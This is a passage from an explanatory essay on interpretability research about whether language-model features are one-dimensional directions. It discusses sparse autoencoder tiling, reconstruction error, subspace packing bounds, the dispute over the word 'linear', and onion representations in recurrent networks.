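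They offer two rough ways to estimate α. The first takes α from the rate at which language models improve with size, on the speculative assumption that models learn features in order of frequency. This gives α = 0.07 or 0.34, depending on which published exponent is used. With β = 0.05, the slope they measured on spheres in six to eight dimensions, both values put the dictionary in the harmful case. We calculate that a dictionary 100 times larger would find 92 times as many features if α = 0.07, and 37 times as many if α = 0.34.

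The second estimate uses latents directly. In two Gemma Scope autoencoders, which are public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. Michaud and colleagues read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26, and β would be greater than α whatever the shapes of the features. We would not rely on this more favourable reading either, because tiling distorts the slope. If a dictionary divides a common feature among many latents, each latent is active less often than the feature.

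Templeton and colleagues provided a useful check by measuring how common a chemical element, city, animal or food had to be before it was more likely than not to have its own latent. In all three dictionaries, this threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of active latents. In the allocation model, the threshold falls as N to the power −(1+α) or −(1+β), whichever exponent is closer to zero. An observed exponent near −1 therefore means that the smaller of α and β is close to zero.

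This is evidence against α = 0.5 with an equally large β, but it doesn't show which of the two is small. If α is near zero, as it would be if features followed Zipf's law (the n-th most common item is about 1/n as common as the first), dictionaries should find features almost in proportion to their size. If β is near zero and α is larger, the dictionaries are in the harmful case.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in the decoder directions. If many latents cover one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour that points in almost the same direction. For Gemma 2 2B, nearest neighbours were much more similar than random directions, but few were extremely similar. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined, one latent in each of these pairs was dead across more than 250 million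 tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. Many of the live latents were active on single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold there and then lost one latent of each pair.

An autoencoder for the image classifier InceptionV1 had many more close neighbours among its latents. These could be tiles or duplicates. An L1 penalty hardly discourages duplicates, since two identical latents can split one activation between them without increasing the penalty.

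The Gemma result is good evidence against very fine tiling of circles and other curves. On a circle centred on zero, 26 evenly spaced latents are enough for neighbours to have a cosine similarity above 0.97. The result is much weaker evidence about higher-dimensional shapes, which have a small β. We estimate that 10,000 evenly spaced latents on a sphere in seven dimensions could have a nearest-neighbour similarity of only about 0.88, and that reaching 0.97 would take roughly 700,000. An entire dictionary of 262,000 latents could therefore tile such a sphere without producing the close pairs that Michaud and colleagues looked for.

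### The part that dictionaries leave out

If an autoencoder used latents for common manifolds that it would otherwise have used for rare features, those rare features would be missing from its reconstruction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error vector x − x̂, the part of each Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 activation vector that an autoencoder fails to reproduce.

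A linear map from the activation vector to the reconstruction error predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Missing features could explain this. If a feature has no latent, the reconstruction omits its entire contribution, which a linear map can approximately recover from the activation vector.

The linear map could not predict some of the error, which they call nonlinear error. In middle layers of the two Gemma models, with the number of active latents held fixed, nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the total variance as the dictionaries grew, and only the linear part shrank. They therefore suspect that most of the features still to be learned are in the linear part. Two results from training a new autoencoder on each part support this. The autoencoder for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for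 the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary features.

Tiling could cause nonlinear error, though the study did not test for manifolds. On our circle with eight latents, one active at a time, the error changes direction abruptly at each boundary, and we calculate that a linear map could predict only about 5% of it. But this error should shrink quickly in larger dictionaries, by a factor of about nine from 8 latents to 24. A nonlinear error that stays constant as the dictionary grows would fit better with high-dimensional surfaces, where extra latents help very little, or with curves that receive no extra latents.

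A weak encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. Replacing the encoder with a search for better activations reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Extrapolating from these dictionaries suggests that larger ones would not remove it.

### How many multidimensional features could fit

A model might also have room for far more multidimensional features than any dictionary has found. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues ask how many k-dimensional subspaces fit into d dimensions if unit vectors from different subspaces may have a dot product of at most δ. For single directions, the number is at least exp(Cdδ²), where C is a constant.

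Their lower bound for subspaces comes from bundling such directions into groups of k. The trouble is that small overlaps add up. When each bundle contains k directions, a vector in one can overlap with a vector in the other by about k times as much as any two of the original directions do. To compensate, the original directions must overlap about k times less, and because the exponent depends on the square of the overlap, it shrinks by a factor of k²:

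number of subspaces ≥ (1/k) exp(Cdδ²/k²)

Their upper bound is exp(C(d − k)δ² log(1/δ)), with a different constant C. (The printed theorem has a different exponent, which does not match the proof.) A simpler argument shows why the upper bound is so much higher. If we pick one direction from each subspace, the chosen directions must be nearly perpendicular to each other. There can therefore be at most as many subspaces as nearly perpendicular directions, but the argument does not show that there must be far fewer.

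If a space had room for a trillion directions, the lower bound with the same constant would guarantee only about 500 planes, because the exponent drops to a quarter and the result is then halved. The upper bound would still be a trillion. Engels and colleagues acknowledge this "large exponential gap" and suggest that, if the lower bound is close to the truth, models have a strong incentive to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

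We think the lower bound is much too low when k is small, because bundling is a wasteful way to build subspaces and choosing them at random works better. Two random directions overlap by more than δ with probability roughly exp(−dδ²/2). To check two random subspaces, it is enough to compare a fine grid of directions in one with a similar grid in the other. The number of comparisons grows exponentially with k but does not depend on d. The number of subspaces that fit is therefore at least about exp(C′dδ² − ck), where C′ and c are constants. The extra dimensions subtract ck from the exponent instead of dividing it by k².

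For planes in a space with thousands of dimensions, that subtraction matters little unless δ is very small. A model could then fit exponentially many circles, with an exponent close to the one for single directions, so lack of room probably doesn't explain why Engels and colleagues found so few.

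## What remains of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis claims that activation vectors are sparse sums of features and that each feature lies along a single direction. The calendar circles challenge only the second claim. The original title of the paper by Engels and colleagues, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, suggested a broader challenge and started an argument about the word "linear".

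### The dispute over "linear"

Olah replied in Anthropic's updates for July 2024. He conceded that *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he had co-written, ran two claims together: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He proposed keeping the word "linear" for the second. In his sense, a representation is linear if it has two properties:

1. **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, their vectors add up.
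2. **Intensity as scaling:** making a feature stronger multiplies its vector by a larger number.

Neither addition nor scaling limits a feature to one dimension. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, and might even get easier. If addition or scaling failed, he wrote, "it's back to the drawing board", because researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a model's weights.

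Engels and colleagues then changed "Linear" in their title to "One-Dimensionally Linear". They explain in a footnote that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension. They add that the discussion led to a consensus on the two-part hypothesis.

Researchers agree that the calendar circles exist, but not on what "linear" means. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, still list the circles as counterexamples. In the same month, Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treated them as compatible with linearity because an invertible linear map sends planes to planes, just as it sends lines to lines.

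### Which claims curved features contradict

If the claim of one direction per feature covers every feature, a single irreducible multidimensional feature refutes it. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated a weak version, that some or many features are directions, from a strong one, that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Lee and colleagues shorten the strong version to "all". A handful of calendar circles refutes "all" but provides little evidence about "the vast majority".

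Multidimensional features can still combine by addition, as the hypothesis claims. A circle can occupy its own plane and be added to whatever else the activation vector contains. Olah notes that near-perpendicular subspaces are sufficient for this but not strictly necessary.

It also remains true that a larger multiple of a vector means more of the same thing, but this restricts the shapes that a feature can have, because any change of meaning has to change the vector's direction. Suppose a model stored colours on a flat disc centred on zero, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre. Halving the vector for a vivid red would give the vector for a pale red, so the same vector could mean a faint trace of vivid red or a strong presence of pale red. Raising the disc off zero in a third dimension would give the two reds different directions, and the weekday cone already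 has such a dimension.

Olah considered adding a third property, linear readout, which means that a linear function can recover a feature's strength up to some noise. He was unsure how to formalise it for multidimensional features, or whether it belonged in the definition. Whether the weekday cone described earlier has this property depends on where the circle's centre lies. If the centre is away from zero, a dot product with the cone's axis gives the strength exactly, whatever the day. If the centre is at zero and the days are equally common, any linear readout averages to zero at every strength, so it explains none of the variation in strength.

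A readout for one position on a curve has a different problem, because neighbouring points have similar directions. Suppose two features have directions 10 degrees apart. To respond to the first but not the second, a readout in their plane must be perpendicular to the second, which puts it 80 degrees from the first. The direction used to read a feature can therefore be far from the direction used to write it. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of activation space, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw. The two transformations are the same only for rotations and reflections, so a steering vector and a probe are evidence for different versions of the hypothesis.

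An older version of the hypothesis concerns relations between words, such as the roughly constant step from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". The relation "next day" cannot work this way. If adding one vector v took every day to the next, adding it seven times would take Monday back to Monday, so v would have to be zero. This follows from the days forming a cycle, wherever their seven points lie. Rotating by one-seventh of a turn does work, and rotation is a linear map, but it doesn't add the same vector to every day. Constant steps are also less reliable for ordinary relations than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on the original analogy tests but below 30% on a larger benchmark.

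### Two formal versions with curved features

What Engels and colleagues call the multidimensional superposition hypothesis adds conditions to their sum V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …, in which the matrix Vᵢ places feature i in its own subspace. There are many more features than the activation vector has entries. Each fᵢ is sparse, low-dimensional and irreducible, and is zero on inputs where the feature is not active. The matrices are pairwise δ-orthogonal, which means that

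|u · w| ≤ δ

for every unit vector u in the subspace of one matrix and every unit vector w in the subspace of another. The one-dimensional hypothesis is the special case in which every fᵢ is a single number. (A one-dimensional feature has no second part to split off, so it counts as irreducible automatically.)

Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis "a stricter version" of the one-dimensional hypothesis, which is surprising for a generalisation. We think the two are equivalent as printed. We can choose two perpendicular directions in any plane Vᵢ and treat the coordinates along them as separate one-dimensional features. All the directions still overlap by at most δ, and the one-dimensional hypothesis does not require its features to be independent.

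The new version would be stricter if its formal statement included a condition that appears only in the text just before it, that the irreducible features are independent of one another. With that condition, the cosine and sine of a day's angle could not be separate features, because each depends on the other. But exact independence is surely too strict for real text, where a mention of thunder makes a mention of lightning more likely.

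Bhalla and colleagues use a more geometric version, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = Σ (Vᵢγᵢ(θᵢ) + bᵢ), where the sum runs over the active manifolds

Here θᵢ is the position on manifold i, given in a few intrinsic coordinates, and the smooth map γᵢ maps those coordinates to a point on a curve or surface. The matrix Vᵢ places this shape in activation space, and bᵢ shifts it within its subspace. Only a small share of the manifolds is active at once. If every manifold is a ray from zero, each term is a positive multiple of a fixed direction, and the formula reduces to the ordinary hypothesis. An intrinsic dimension of one is not enough for this, since a circle has that too.

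This version does not require the features to be irreducible or their subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues use it as a setting for proofs and state that they do not claim neural networks satisfy it.

### What the formal versions rule out

Neither version rules out much by itself. Any finite set of activation vectors lies on some smooth curve, so a single active manifold with an intrinsic dimension of one can fit any data we collect. That curve would span the whole activation space and explain nothing. The hypotheses rule out more only if we limit the span dimension of each feature and the number of features active at once, and neither definition specifies these limits.

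Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem for the weak version of the original hypothesis. Finding one linear feature does not show that the next one will be linear, and researchers have to repeat the search for every new model. They argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

The best example for defenders of the hypothesis is a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy, but could tell black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. The lower accuracy looks like evidence for a non-linear code, but the model's vectors were the same in both tests and only the choice of feature changed. Changing the feature also works for calendar circles, where "cosine of the day's angle" lies along one direction even though "day of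 the week" does not.

Addition is easier to test because it predicts the vectors for combinations of features. Suppose a model represents both a weekday and a month in one vector, and we average its vectors for each of the 84 combinations. If the two features add, a baseline, six differences between days and eleven differences between months determine all 84 averages. Fitting these 18 vectors leaves 66 averages that could contradict the hypothesis.

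Gupta and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind by swapping weekday names in web text. The seven days mostly moved together, as addition predicts. The remaining spread could be noise, variation in strength or a failure of addition. The experiment measured only the weekday plane.

### Codes in which magnitude carries identity

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe an encoding that departs much further from Olah's definition. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time and updates a single vector after each one. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order.

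The smallest networks seem to give each symbol one direction and use its size to record the position. Suppose the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the symbols A and B have perpendicular directions. The network would store the sequence B, A, B as

h = 1.01 B + 0.1 A

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs B, the symbol with the largest coefficient. It then receives B as its next input and subtracts the first layer, leaving 0.1 A + 0.01 B. A now has the largest coefficient, so the network outputs A next and continues the same way. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

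The idea that scaling a vector changes only a feature's intensity fails here, because multiplying the contribution of A by ten moves A from the second position to the first, whereas multiplying a Tuesday vector by ten represents Tuesday more strongly. Linear readout also fails, because no fixed dot product can recover the third symbol before the network has removed the first.

The representation is still additive in a sense, because the vector is a sum of directions. It even fits the original one-dimensional formula if the features are "amount of A" and "amount of B". But the task requires the symbol at each position, and that information is in the digits of the amounts. A sparse autoencoder could find a perfect latent for every symbol, but no grouping of those latents would reveal the symbols' order.

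Csordás and colleagues tested this account by trying to change one stored symbol without affecting the rest. They compared three assumptions about the code: a separate subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring positions, and an onion representation. The table shows how often each intervention worked.

| Size of the running vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
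|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The comparison favours the onion more than it should. The subspace tests assign each dimension to at most one position or pair, so a linear code with overlapping subspaces would fail them. The onion intervention learns a different scale for every entry of the vector, so it can change a symbol's direction as well as its magnitude. This flexibility may explain why the intervention also works on large networks that have separate subspaces.

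Probes on networks of size 64 provide better evidence. Neither a linear probe nor a small non-linear network could decode the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

Csordás and colleagues found onions only in small GRUs, on a task that needs the symbols in a fixed order. They suspect that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, could learn similar codes, but did not test any. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that layer normalisation, which rescales activation vectors, may encourage models to store features as directions. Rescaling would interfere with a code that used the length of the whole vector, but it would not rule out an onion, because it leaves the ratios between the onion's layers unchanged.

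### Smith's case against a complete catalogue

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, mainly criticized the strong feature hypothesis. It combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that every direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. This implies that a large enough list of labelled directions would completely describe a model.

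He argues that a longer list of latents can be a worse description. If a model represents coloured shapes with three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe them. A larger dictionary might instead learn nine, one for each combination, which would not show that colour and shape vary separately. Tiling a curve loses information in a similar way, because a list of positions does not show that they belong to one scale.

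Smith also doubts that a model has to represent all of its knowledge explicitly. A chess program can choose a move because it came out best in a search through hundreds of positions. The program stores the decision somewhere, but it may have no vector that represents the reason. Philosophers following Daniel Dennett call this tacit representation. Replacing directions with curves does not answer this objection, because a point on a curve is as explicit as a point on a line. Smith says that Olah's broader definition leaves most of his own arguments unchanged.

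A commenter on the essay suggests that existing methods cannot distinguish a model whose features are not all directions from one whose features are directions that people cannot interpret. Smith replies that the two can be distinguished, because a structure with a clear function that does not fit the feature picture would count against the hypothesis. He cites the calendar circles as evidence that the one-dimensional picture, at least, is incomplete. He later adds that one could rescue the strong hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he calls a common move.

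In a later review of the essay, Smith says that he should have written "is wrong" in the title. He argues that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how that feature understands the concept, which leads to a regress. This seems to rule out treating a list of labels as a full explanation. It is less of a problem for the claim that features are the variables a model computes with, which Smith considers more defensible, though he remains sceptical.

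### Amend, replace or keep

Olah and Engels et al. treat multidimensional features as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis. Their best argument is that the existing evidence still holds. A probe or steering vector for Tuesday works along Tuesday's ray, whether or not that ray belongs to a cone. The main change is that a feature can correspond to a multidimensional subspace instead of a single direction.

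But the subspace does not determine the shape inside it, and the shape can matter. In our example curve with three frequencies, the first two coordinates form a perfect circle, but the other four contribute 13/14 of the squared distance between neighbouring points, so they can't be dismissed as noise. Olah warned that what looks like noise beyond a clean projection may be essential to the geometry.

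Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that geometric objects should replace directions as the basic units of interpretability. Directions alone leave out the distances between points, which matter because nearby points have similar meanings in many of the shapes the researchers found. They also point out that standard sparse autoencoders are not yet suited to the amended hypothesis, since their latents are one-dimensional and their loss does not reward keeping a shape together.

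The case is strongest for character counts, where the attention heads use the shape of the whole curve. It is weaker for weekdays and months, because their circles can arise from word statistics alone and Llama 3.1 8B appears to turn months into ordinary numbers before adding. Bhalla and colleagues also accept that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error preserves the geometry, but they object to how it organises the information.

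The remaining option is to keep discrete latents. Olah's note supports this, since he thinks any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that such features capture much of the information in activation vectors, and that researchers have used them to explain how models write poems and answer basic questions. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features comes closest to a direct defence from 2026. It starts from one-dimensional atoms, and many of the directions it predicts should be stable did recur across dictionary sizes.

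A fine enough tiling can reconstruct any curve, so none of this shows that the latents on a curve are separate features. Seven latents are a reasonable description of the weekdays because the vectors form seven clusters, although a list of latents leaves out the order of the days. They are also enough for tasks such as detecting mentions of Tuesday. For character counts, a description in terms of discrete latents has to include every interaction between the latents for the count and those for the line width.

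This difference would allow a direct test. If each quantity has ten latents, the discrete description of a boundary head needs a table of up to 100 weights. On our idealised curve, the same comparison needs one number, which is how far the head slides one curve along the other. One could fit both descriptions on half of the line widths, then predict the head's attention on the other half. If the curve is the better unit, it should predict attention at the new widths with far fewer fitted numbers, while a table with no entries for those widths would provide no basis for a prediction.
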